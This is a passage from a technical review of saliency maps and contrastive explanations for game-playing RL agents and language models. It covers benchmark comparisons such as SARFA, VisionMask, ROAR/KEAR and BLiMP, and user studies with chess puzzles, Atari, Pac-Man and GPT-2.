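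The study suggests that the original formula measures a general increase in entropy across the outputs. The algebra points to a simpler reason. Suppose that blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by Δ**h**, and that **w**ₐ contains the output weights for action *a*. The Q-value of *a* then changes by **w**ₐ · Δ**h**, and the region's saliency is

½ Σ (**w**ₐ · Δ**h**)².

If the weights are independent and random with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected saliency for *n* actions is ½*n*σ²‖Δ**h**‖². With random weights, the map therefore mostly shows how strongly each region affects the last hidden layer. The trained map looks similar, so it probably shows much the same. Computing the map for a single action keeps the sign of **w**ₐ · Δ**h** and avoids averaging over the actions.

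The randomisation test cannot check whether a method has its positive and negative values the right way round. The study compares the original map with both the new map and its negative, then keeps the higher similarity, so a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged. This is reasonable for detecting maps that ignore the weights.

The similarity measures can also mislead. LIME's maps stayed similar on a measure that responds to edges, probably because LIME divides a given screen into the same blocks every time. LIME did well on the other two measures.

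### State value and choice of action in four Atari games

The same study also runs insertion tests on the five methods. Each test starts with a screen that is entirely black or filled with random noise and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. At each step, the study records two measures for the action being explained. It uses the Q-value, divided by its value on the intact screen, to test explanations of the state value, and an estimate of the advantage to test explanations of the choice.

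The study estimates the advantage as the action's Q-value minus the unweighted average of all the Q-values. For Left, this is 8 − 6.33 = 1.67. With *n* actions, the estimate equals (*n* − 1)/*n* times the difference between the chosen action's Q-value and the unweighted average of its alternatives' Q-values, so the test is contrastive.

The table shows the average areas for the black screens. For LIME, it gives the best of three versions that divide the screen into blocks differently.

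| Game and output | Occlusion | Greydanus-style | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.07 |
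| Frostbite, Q-value | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | **1.11** | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA had the best result for the advantage in three of the four games but never for the Q-value. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, all the other methods frequently highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. Much like full health in the coin game, the score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

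The ranking of methods depends heavily on how the test covers the screen. When the test used random noise instead of black, SARFA's area for the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man was −0.74, worse than the −0.22 of a random map. The version of SARFA in the main comparison used black circles. A version that used blur reached 1.12 on the noise test but only 0.23 on the black one. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map scored better for the advantage on the noise test than every method in the main comparison.

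The study chose each method's settings by trying 4,918 combinations on a small set of states and scoring them with the insertion test itself. It tuned all five methods this way, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the areas are probably higher than untuned methods would achieve.

Many of the Q-value areas are above 1, although every curve ends at exactly 1. The agents must therefore have valued many partly covered screens more highly than the intact ones. The pixels still missing may have been evidence that lowers the Q-value, or the network may respond erratically to screens unlike those in its training. The study found that its agents sometimes gave even a fully covered screen a higher value than the original. For these agents, a rise after removal is therefore weaker evidence of a negative contribution than it was for VGG19.

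The results support using a method designed to explain choices. They do not show whether SARFA's formula is better than simply subtracting one action's occlusion map from another's, because the study did not include that comparison.

### VisionMask in six environments

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D game VizDoom and the driving simulator Highway. One of their tests uses the saliency map as a mask, keeping each pixel to the extent that the map highlights it and filling in the rest with background. The agent then chooses again. *Accuracy* is the percentage of states in which it takes the same action as before.

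| Environment | Greydanus-style | SARFA | LIME | RISE | Explainer | VisionMask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9 | 16.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 92.2 | **95.9** |
| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 90.2 | **98.7** |
| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 90.1 | 92.0 | 95.3 | **99.6** |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1 | 42.4 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 97.6 | **98.7** |
| VizDoom | 75.2 | 76.1 | 72.1 | 83.8 | 84.2 | **87.8** |
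| Highway | 92.7 | 97.6 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 95.0 | **98.1** |

VisionMask has the highest accuracy in every environment, but its lead over SARFA ranges from 79 percentage points on Super Mario Bros to half a point on Highway. The test also favors VisionMask, because its training rewards maps that make the agent repeat its action when it sees only the highlighted pixels, which is almost exactly what accuracy measures. Zuo and colleagues tested it on states held out from training, so the results show that it learned this task well, but the other perturbation methods were never trained for it.

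RISE's maps score high accuracy even though, as Zuo and colleagues note, they contain little information. The maps spread their values almost evenly over the screen, so the mask keeps nearly everything and the agent usually acts as before.

Accuracy can also penalise a map for showing evidence against the choice. In the coin game, a map that highlights only the coin on the left makes the agent go left. If the map also highlights the coin on the right, the agent sees 3 points on the left and 5 on the right, and goes right. A map meant to show evidence both for and against a choice would need separate masks for its positive and negative values.

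The deletion and insertion results give a more detailed comparison. Each is the area under the curve for the probability of the chosen action, in percent.

| Environment | Deletion: SARFA | Deletion: VisionMask | Insertion: SARFA | Insertion: VisionMask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Mario Bros | 55.6 | 20.4 | 21.4 | 67.6 |
| Enduro | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 41.2 |
| Seaquest | 7.6 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 34.3 |
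| Ms. Pac-Man | 18.8 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 62.8 |

In the three Atari games, the two methods score similarly on deletion but very differently on insertion. SARFA seems to find parts of the screen that the agent needs, but those parts alone are not enough to make it choose the action. This fits Zuo and colleagues' argument that perturbing one region at a time misses joint effects.

They also credit the contrast between actions for VisionMask's lead over Explainer, a similar method that groups all the other actions together, but the evidence for this is less clear. On Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion area was 67.6 and Explainer's was 49.0. Training VisionMask with Explainer's penalty on map size lowered its area only to 64.3, so the penalty accounts for little of the gap. Filling the hidden pixels with black instead of background lowered it to 51.7. None of the reported variants removes the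 terms that contrast the actions, which would test this directly.

### Changing the game state

Covering part of a screen can create an image that the game would never produce. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the game instead. They used versions of Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, that let a program move an object or edit the score and then draw a normal screen. They tested gradient maps, Greydanus-style maps and the object maps of Iyer and colleagues.

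The first test examined the well-known claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball through a gap in the bricks. The saliency map highlighted the gap, which seemed to support the claim. If the agent recognises gaps in general, the highlight should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle, also changed the pattern. The highlight depended on where the gap was, so it could not show that the agent had learned to aim at gaps.

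In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero from time to time, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes altered the agent's reward, often because it died early, but hardly changed the saliency of the score. For object maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

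Unsigned saliency could produce this pattern even if it correctly measured the size of the score's influence. Suppose one score increases the lead of turning left over turning right by 4 points, and another reduces it by 4. The agent's behaviour would change, but a map of absolute or squared effects would stay the same, while a signed contrastive map would change sign. Atrey and colleagues did not test signed contrastive maps, so it is unknown whether this happened in Amidar.

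In a third test, Atrey and colleagues checked whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player, as the maps seemed to show. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had no consistent relationship across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. The Greydanus-style maps, which cover all actions, also showed no correlation, so the result cannot be explained entirely by chosen-action maps missing enemies that affect only the rejected actions.

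The maps may have been right about the network despite these failures. The agent may have ignored how far away the enemies were, in which case the mistake was in the human interpretation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* gives this as a reason to test maps by computation instead.

Still, people often publish such interpretations without testing them. In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, and only 3 of the claims had additional experimental support. A contrastive map makes the experiment easy to specify. In the coin game, researchers can remove the enemy and check whether the agent still goes left, which would contradict the map.

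### Comparison with known grammatical evidence

For some sentences, grammar shows which word should decide between two continuations. In "Katherine can't help herself", the name "Katherine" favours "herself" over "himself". Yin and Neubig took examples like this from BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences that differ by one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. They checked how high the deciding word ranked in ordinary and contrastive maps for two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

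One of their measures is the average of 1 divided by the deciding word's rank, so it equals 1 if that word always ranks first. The table averages their results over 11 types of sentence pair.

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
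| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

Contrastive maps do better on average with every method, but most of the gains are small. The sentences are short, so even a random ranking finds the deciding word quickly.

The ordinary maps sometimes score higher than the contrastive ones. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word that rules out "mice" is "this", directly before the noun. For sentences of this type, gradient times input on GPT-2 scored 0.98 with ordinary maps and 0.51 with contrastive ones. In sentences like "Tracy praises those lucky guys", where an adjective separates the deciding word, "those", from the noun, the ordinary maps scored 0.35 and the contrastive ones 0.48. The ordinary maps apparently did well in the first case because they tend to highlight the last word, whatever it is. Yin and Neubig also found that, for most methods, the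 benefit of contrastive maps increased with the distance to the deciding word.

Their results also test the signs of the attributions, because the deciding word should have a positive attribution for the correct word over the incorrect one. With contrastive erasure, the deciding word's average attribution was positive for all 11 sentence types on both models. With ordinary erasure on GPT-2, it was negative for 7 of the 11. For sentences like the one about Katherine, the averages were −0.35 for ordinary erasure and +0.60 for contrastive erasure. The name can lower the model's output for "herself" and still favour it over "himself" if it lowers the output for "himself" more.

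However, contrastive methods do not always give the expected sign. Contrastive gradient times input gave the deciding word a negative average score for 6 of the 11 types on GPT-Neo. The gradient only approximates the effect of erasing the word, which may explain the difference.

This comparison assumes that the models use the same evidence a grammarian would. A model could rank "herself" higher for some other reason, and a faithful map would then score badly. The test is most convincing when two versions of the same method give different results for the same model, as they do here.

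### Retraining on altered inputs

When removing features changes a model's output, the output may have changed because information is missing or because the altered input looks unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the features with the highest attributions from every image, retrains the model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the attributions are good, the retrained model should have low accuracy. They found that many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing features at random.

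Cai and colleagues argue that negative attributions distort this test. ROAR removes the features with the highest values first, so those with negative values stay in the image. In the photograph of the ox, it would remove the face and leave the horns. The horns count against "ox" when the alternative is "hartebeest", but they still distinguish an ox from a teapot, and a retrained network can learn to use them. Its accuracy then stays high even though the map was right about both features.

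Their first remedy removes features in order of absolute attribution. This removes the leftover evidence, but a map with all its signs reversed would get the same result. Their second, KEAR ("keep and retrain"), keeps the features with the highest attributions and removes the rest, so a good map should give high accuracy. In an example using integrated gradients with 90% of the features removed, KEAR's accuracy was over 20% higher than ROAR's. Removing features by absolute value gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 6% below random removal.

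KEAR is the better test of signs, because a map that marked opposing evidence as supporting would keep evidence for the wrong classes. But the shape of the region that remains depends on the class the map explains, so a retrained network might recognise the class from that shape instead of from the pixels inside it.

Retraining also produces a different model from the one under study. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning only the final classification layer, which makes the test about 100 times faster than KEAR. The test would need further changes to work on an agent, because a game screen has no correct label. One option could be to train a copy of the agent to predict the original's actions from masked screens.

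### Attention during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem of untested interpretations by tracking saliency throughout an agent's training. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball in Pong, and average the result over a fixed set of screens. Because the screens stay the same, any change in this average must come from the network's weights.

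They compare the profiles of agents trained with different algorithms or rewards, repeat the main results with other saliency methods, and test whether the profiles correspond to behaviour. In Breakout, for example, they change the colours of the bricks to see how well agents with different profiles cope. They report that the profiles revealed differences between learning algorithms, unintended strategies caused by the reward, and excessive reliance on redundant senses in simulated human movement, and they connect each pattern to measurable behaviour.

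This evidence is much stronger than a few selected screens, but it concerns how much an agent relies on an object, not which action the object favours. The profile traces relevance back from the network's output without subtracting a rival action. Averaging signed relevance over many screens can also make an object's positive and negative effects cancel out.

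## Studies of people using saliency maps of an agent's choices

A saliency map can accurately reflect how an agent's network chooses actions and still be of little use to the person looking at it. Researchers have given people saliency maps or reward bars and asked them to solve chess puzzles, spot a flawed agent, predict an agent's next move or describe its strategy. These tasks call for different abilities, so a map that helps with one may not help with another.

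### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players. The puzzles had an average difficulty of 1800. Players saw each puzzle either without a saliency map or with a map from one of three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus-style | Iyer-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
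| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps helped players, while the other two kinds hurt their performance. Puri and colleagues write that the Iyer-style maps were marginally better than no map because they highlight few pieces, but their table contradicts this. With those maps, players' accuracy was 32 percentage points lower than with no map, and they took 25 seconds longer. The paper's opening summary says SARFA had nearly 25% better accuracy and took 31% less time than existing approaches, which doesn't match the table either. With SARFA's maps, accuracy was 32 points higher and the time about 6% shorter than with the Greydanus-style maps, the better of the two earlier kinds.

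The table has no margins of error. If every player tried all 15 puzzles and the four conditions came up equally often, each percentage is based on about 150 attempts, and SARFA's 16-point gain over no map is nearly three times its standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts by the same player, or on the same puzzle, are not independent.

The study measured how well people solve puzzles, not how well they understand the engine. SARFA computes its map from the engine's chosen move, which in a puzzle is normally the solution, so the map can work as a hint. Circling the piece to move would probably raise the scores too. A player who sees four or five pieces highlighted has far fewer moves to consider, whether or not the highlights explain anything about Stockfish.

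The low scores with the other maps suggest that players followed the highlights, since they would have done better by ignoring them. Puri and colleagues observed that the Greydanus-style maps often confused people by marking several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

Testing maps with puzzles also favors those that leave out evidence against rival moves. The disputed pawn on c6 helps explain why the engine did not play Bb4, but highlighting it would only distract a player who is looking for Bb6. Including the pawn could therefore make a map explain the engine's choice better but help the player less.

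Comparing SARFA's maps with highlights made without the engine could help show whether players benefit from the maps because they learn how the engine chooses. Puri and colleagues already have such highlights, because they asked three players rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. If those marks helped club players as much as SARFA's maps did, the gain would not be evidence that anyone had learned how the engine chooses.

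### Spotting an agent that relies on the wrong cue

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people notice when an agent succeeds for the wrong reason. They trained two agents to imitate an expert at Breakout. For one agent, a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen encoded the expert's most likely action, so the agent could copy the answer without following the game. For the control agent, the same pixels had random values. Both agents scored at or above human level, and their play looked nearly identical.

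The researchers showed 31 students videos of the two agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent with the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The students also said what each agent mainly looked at. Without maps, 68% thought the agent with the hints relied on the ball, while with maps, 68% named the hint pixels.

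An unsigned map suits this task well because the fault lies in where the agent gets its information, and viewers can spot that without knowing whether a hint pixel raised or lowered the score of a particular action. The test was also fairly easy, because the cue was conspicuous and did not belong in the game, whereas an agent that misjudges the distance of an enemy would leave no row of bright dots. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing. Even so, 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the right agent.

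### Predicting the next move

Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do. Iyer and colleagues tested this with 40 people and an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. They first checked whether people could connect object saliency maps to the game. Participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three frames of a saliency map came from it. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

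In the prediction task, each of ten clips stopped just as the agent had to choose a direction. Half of the participants then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw object maps of the same three frames. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. With 20 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +9 percentage points, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. (This assumes that the spreads the researchers report are standard deviations.)

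The maps also replaced the screenshots, so people in the map group no longer saw the walls and could not always tell what an object was. Their equal accuracy means that the maps made up for some lost information.

The averages hide large differences between clips. In one, a cherry lay to the left and a line of pellets below. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that the agent would go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would go down and mentioned the dark dots below in their explanations. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The cherry example suggests that a map is most useful when the agent's goals differ from a human player's. But the map was computed for the action that people had to predict, so it may have revealed the answer, as in the chess study.

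Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for each prediction before showing the explanation. To predict well, people had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new situation. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course, worked through the same 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, where the agent had to attack one of four objects each time. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one saw the game with reward bars, and one saw the game with both. The bars showed the agent's expected reward of each type for every available action.

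No group's predictions improved over the session, and no type of explanation was best throughout. Some decisions were so easy that at least three quarters of the people without any explanation predicted them. On three other decisions, the people without explanations did best and those with both maps and bars did worst. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, which people could guess from a simple rule of thumb. Some of those with maps and bars tried to take everything into account and reasoned their way to a different answer.

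In a harder case, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had only reward bars got this wrong. A few people who had both reward bars and saliency maps got it right, apparently because the maps had shown them how much the agent's own health mattered.

People who had both explanations also took longer, by more than the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars added together. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

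The results are somewhat better for image classifiers. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which saliency maps helped people predict a classifier's decision, although participants were still right only about 60% of the time.

### Describing how an agent decides

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe the agent's method in their own words. They scored each answer on four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

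| Comparison of scores | *p*-value |
| --- | --- |
| Maps and bars against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 0.086 |

The evidence for reward bars is fairly strong, but the evidence for saliency maps does not meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Only the two together produced significantly better descriptions than no explanation.

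The two kinds of explanation also seemed to draw attention to different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. That is only slightly more than one would expect by chance, since half of all participants saw maps. The result for the bars is clearer. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the bars. This was a real fault in the agent's predictions, caused by the random moves it had made in training. (Anderson and colleagues coded the answers for 18 ideas and singled out those on which the groups differed, so these counts are better treated as leads than as tests.)

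Huber and colleagues combined saliency maps with summaries that showed an agent's behaviour in selected scenes. In one task, participants judged which of two Pac-Man agents played better, and in another they reflected on an agent's strategy. Some summaries showed situations that the agent was likely to meet, and others showed situations in which its choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward. The experiment also varied whether the summaries included saliency maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

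People who saw the important situations did much better on both tasks than people who saw the likely ones. Adding saliency maps helped people identify some of what an agent relied on, but in most cases it did not significantly improve their performance.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why people may struggle with saliency maps. A heat map is hard to read while a video is moving. It also shows which parts of the screen matter to the agent, but people without training find it hard to work out how that information affects the decision.

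### Identifying what an agent values

Septon and colleagues therefore replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They ran two online studies, one with a driving simulator (127 participants after screening) and one with Pac-Man (159). The agents had different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

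As in the earlier study, people saw either important or typical situations, with or without reward bars. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games (*p* between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without bars, important situations were better than typical ones only in Pac-Man. Combining important situations with bars was no better overall than bars alone, though it may have helped in two difficult cases where the agent's preferences were close. The table gives the proportion of correct answers.

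| What participants saw | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical situations, no bars | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Important situations, no bars | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Typical situations with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important situations with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The margins of error for the two conditions with bars overlap in both columns. Each question had three possible answers, so 0.31 is about what participants would score by guessing. Even the fullest explanation therefore did not convey the preference for blue ghosts.

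The comparison isn't entirely even, because people without bars watched videos while people with bars saw still images. More importantly, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task closely matches the explanation. Participants had to say which reward matters most to the agent, and the bars show how much of each reward it expects. The match is even closer in Pac-Man, where the researchers determined the correct answers by watching the agents play and inspecting their Q-values, because the bars display those same Q-values split by reward type.

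Participants could also know which reward an agent expects most of without knowing why it chose an action. In Pac-Man, they saw bars only for the action the agent took. A tall bar for normal pills could mean that the agent turned left to reach them, or that there were plenty of pills in every direction. In the second case, the pills would not affect the choice, like full health in the coin game. The driving study showed bars for all five actions, so participants could have compared them, but they didn't need to do so to answer the questions.

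In two further experiments, published in 2023, Septon and colleagues tested the paired simulated runs mentioned earlier, which show the agent's preferred action next to its second-best one. Participants saw reward bars, pairs of runs, or both. The program selected the moments where the two runs ended in states of very different value. In the first experiment, 90 people each saw one type of explanation for three agents. In the second, 50 people each saw all three types, with a different agent for each type.

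In both experiments, people who saw both the runs and the bars gave significantly more correct answers about the agents' priorities than people who saw only one of them. This is plausible because the runs show consequences and the bars show expectations, but people who saw both also had more information. Unlike in the strategy game, the extra material did not overwhelm them.

### Asking people whether a map helped

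Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine decisions from Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest, each with a VisionMask map, and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. More than 89% said yes. Zuo and colleagues conclude that VisionMask significantly improves human understanding of agents.

The result supports only the weaker conclusion that people found the maps helpful. In describing the study, Zuo and colleagues don't mention a comparison with other maps or plain screenshots, or a task that participants could get wrong. A map that highlights the Piranha Plant next to Mario looks sensible to anyone who knows the game, regardless of how the network chose its action, so the same people might also have approved of maps from the other methods.

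Other experiments give reason for caution about such ratings, which evidently do not reflect what people have learned from an explanation. In the 2022 driving study, people with reward bars judged the agents' priorities better than people without them, but they were no more confident or satisfied with the explanation. In the Pac-Man study, people who watched videos of important situations were about as satisfied as those who had bars, although they got significantly fewer answers right. In the 2023 experiments, the combined explanation worked best, but confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

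### Whether people saw positive and negative evidence separately

None of these studies tested the effect of showing people positive and negative attributions separately. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues and VisionMask are unsigned, and SARFA's are meant to be. Huber and colleagues explain that negative relevance is evidence against a decision, but their experiment compared showing people maps with showing them none, not signed maps with unsigned ones.

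The object maps in the Ms. Pac-Man study came closest. Iyer and colleagues say that the shading of each object shows its "valence", meaning whether its influence was positive or negative, but elsewhere they say it shows relative importance. Either way, positive and negative influences appeared in the same grey-scale picture, and no group saw the same map without the sign. The result of 58.0% against 56.5% therefore does not measure the sign's own effect. Even a participant who read the shading perfectly would have learned only how an object affected the value of the chosen move. That can be the opposite of its effect on the choice, as the earlier example of the two-way ghost showed.

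People did see signed numbers in the strategy game, because a reward bar can be negative. Eight participants noticed that the agent expected too large a loss from harming its own side, which they could do because that loss had its own bar. This is limited evidence that people without training can use negative evidence when it is clearly labeled. But the label named a type of reward, such as damage to a friendly fort, and an expected loss of points is much easier to understand than a blue patch over part of a screen.

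People in these studies mostly saw maps without a usable sign, so the modest results for saliency maps are not evidence for or against signed maps. Signed maps might not do better, because readers can misinterpret signs too, and showing two maps instead of one would add to the load that slowed people down in the strategy game.

A direct test would give two groups the same attributions, with signs for one group only, and ask a question whose answer depends on the sign. In the coin game, for example, the unsigned map for Left over Right shows 3 for the coin on the left, 4 for the enemy and 5 for the coin on the right. Participants asked which single object could be removed without sending the agent right would have no reason to pick the one with the largest number. With signs, the coin on the right has −5, which shows that removing it would only strengthen the choice of Left. Researchers could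 get the correct answers by running the agent without each object. They could also ask for predictions about objects that are not on the map, so that the map would not give away the answers.

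## Studies comparing contrastive with non-contrastive explanations

People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, so an explanation that addresses it should serve them better. It can leave out everything the two outcomes share, which should make it shorter and easier to follow. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) adds that the alternative shows what the questioner has misunderstood, so addressing it should also teach them more.

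Most of this reasoning comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Whether a program's contrastive explanations help people is a separate question. Experiments have measured whether people like these explanations better, work faster with them, predict the model more accurately and make better decisions, with different results.

### Predicting a language model's next word

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive saliency maps help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning read the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and chose the word they thought GPT-2 had preferred. Ten of the 20 word pairs came from grammar examples, such as "herself" and "himself", and the rest were words GPT-2 often confuses, such as "wine" and "grape".

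Each student worked through 10 pairs with 40 sentences each, which produced 4,000 answers. Each pair was randomly assigned one of four types of map or no explanation, and this stayed the same for all 40 sentences. In half of the sentences, GPT-2 had given the wrong word a higher probability, so students could not do well just by choosing the word that really came next.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and how often students said the explanation was useful.

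| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Judged useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

With both methods, the contrastive maps led to about 1.5 percentage points more correct answers than the ordinary ones. Yin and Neubig call this gain significant, but its *p*-value is 0.050, right at the usual threshold. They calculated the *p*-value with a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. A plain comparison of the 1,600 answers with contrastive maps and the 1,600 with ordinary maps has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the gain.

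It is also unclear which sentences the gain comes from. In the raw percentages, it comes entirely from sentences where GPT-2 was wrong. In the statistical model, there is a clear gain where GPT-2 was right (*p* = 0.005) and none where it was wrong. The two analyses can disagree because the mix of students and word pairs happened to differ between types of map, and ten students are too few for such differences to average out.

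When GPT-2 was wrong, students were right at most 52% of the time whichever explanation they saw, about what they would have scored by guessing. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a model's errors with saliency maps. In principle, a contrastive map could reveal such errors. If GPT-2 chose "himself" after "Katherine", a negative value on the name would show that the model had made this choice despite the evidence.

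Contrastive maps had a clearer effect on students' opinions than on their accuracy. Students found them useful more often (*p* < 0.001), although almost all of the difference came from the erasure maps. Students were also more accurate when they found a map useful. With contrastive erasure, they were right 70.5% of the time when they called the map useful and 53.7% when they did not. Yin and Neubig take this as a sign that people can recognise useful explanations to some extent. However, students may have called a map useful when the sentence was easy and the map agreed with their guess. Among answers where students found the map useful, the statistical model showed no advantage for contrastive maps.

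### Predicting an agent's route

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their experiential explanations on 81 people, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down in a small grid world. Some of the coloured objects in the grid were dangerous, but participants did not know which. After the first prediction, the experimenters chose which objects were dangerous so that the prediction was always wrong and everyone had something to learn. Participants then predicted the agent's choice in two more grids.

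| Explanation | Example or content | Both predictions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiential | Going down passes "dangerous blue obstacles" | 86% |
| Q-value | Average of 9.85 going up, 9.69 going down | 67% |
| Heat map | The agent's highest value in every square | 63% |
| None | | 55% |

Each group had only about 20 people, and the experiential explanations were significantly better only than no explanation. The experiential explanations also named the dangerous objects, which was what participants needed to know. The Q-value explanations compared the two routes as well, so the study does not isolate the effect of contrast.

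Comparing the Q-value explanations with the heat maps is a closer test of contrast, because both used the agent's learned values but only the Q-value explanations compared the routes. The two groups did almost equally well. Knowing that one route scores 9.85 and the other 9.69 does not help anyone predict the next choice unless they also know what causes the difference.

### Following a whole policy

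An explanation can also describe what an agent would do in every state, not just one decision. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two ways of doing this for an agent in a maze. Both used decision trees, charts of yes-or-no questions about the agent's location and surroundings.

Every branch of a complete tree ended in an action, such as "up", while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". Alice was another player in the maze, and participants had memorised her rule: go up if the vertical position is below 10, otherwise go down, and stay put if the way is blocked.

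Participants saw a tree and predicted the agent's move from a given square. The researchers recruited 87 people but excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such trees. The remaining 51 each answered four questions with each type of tree, covering every combination of small trees (4 or 5 endings) and large ones (9 or 10).

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
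| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |

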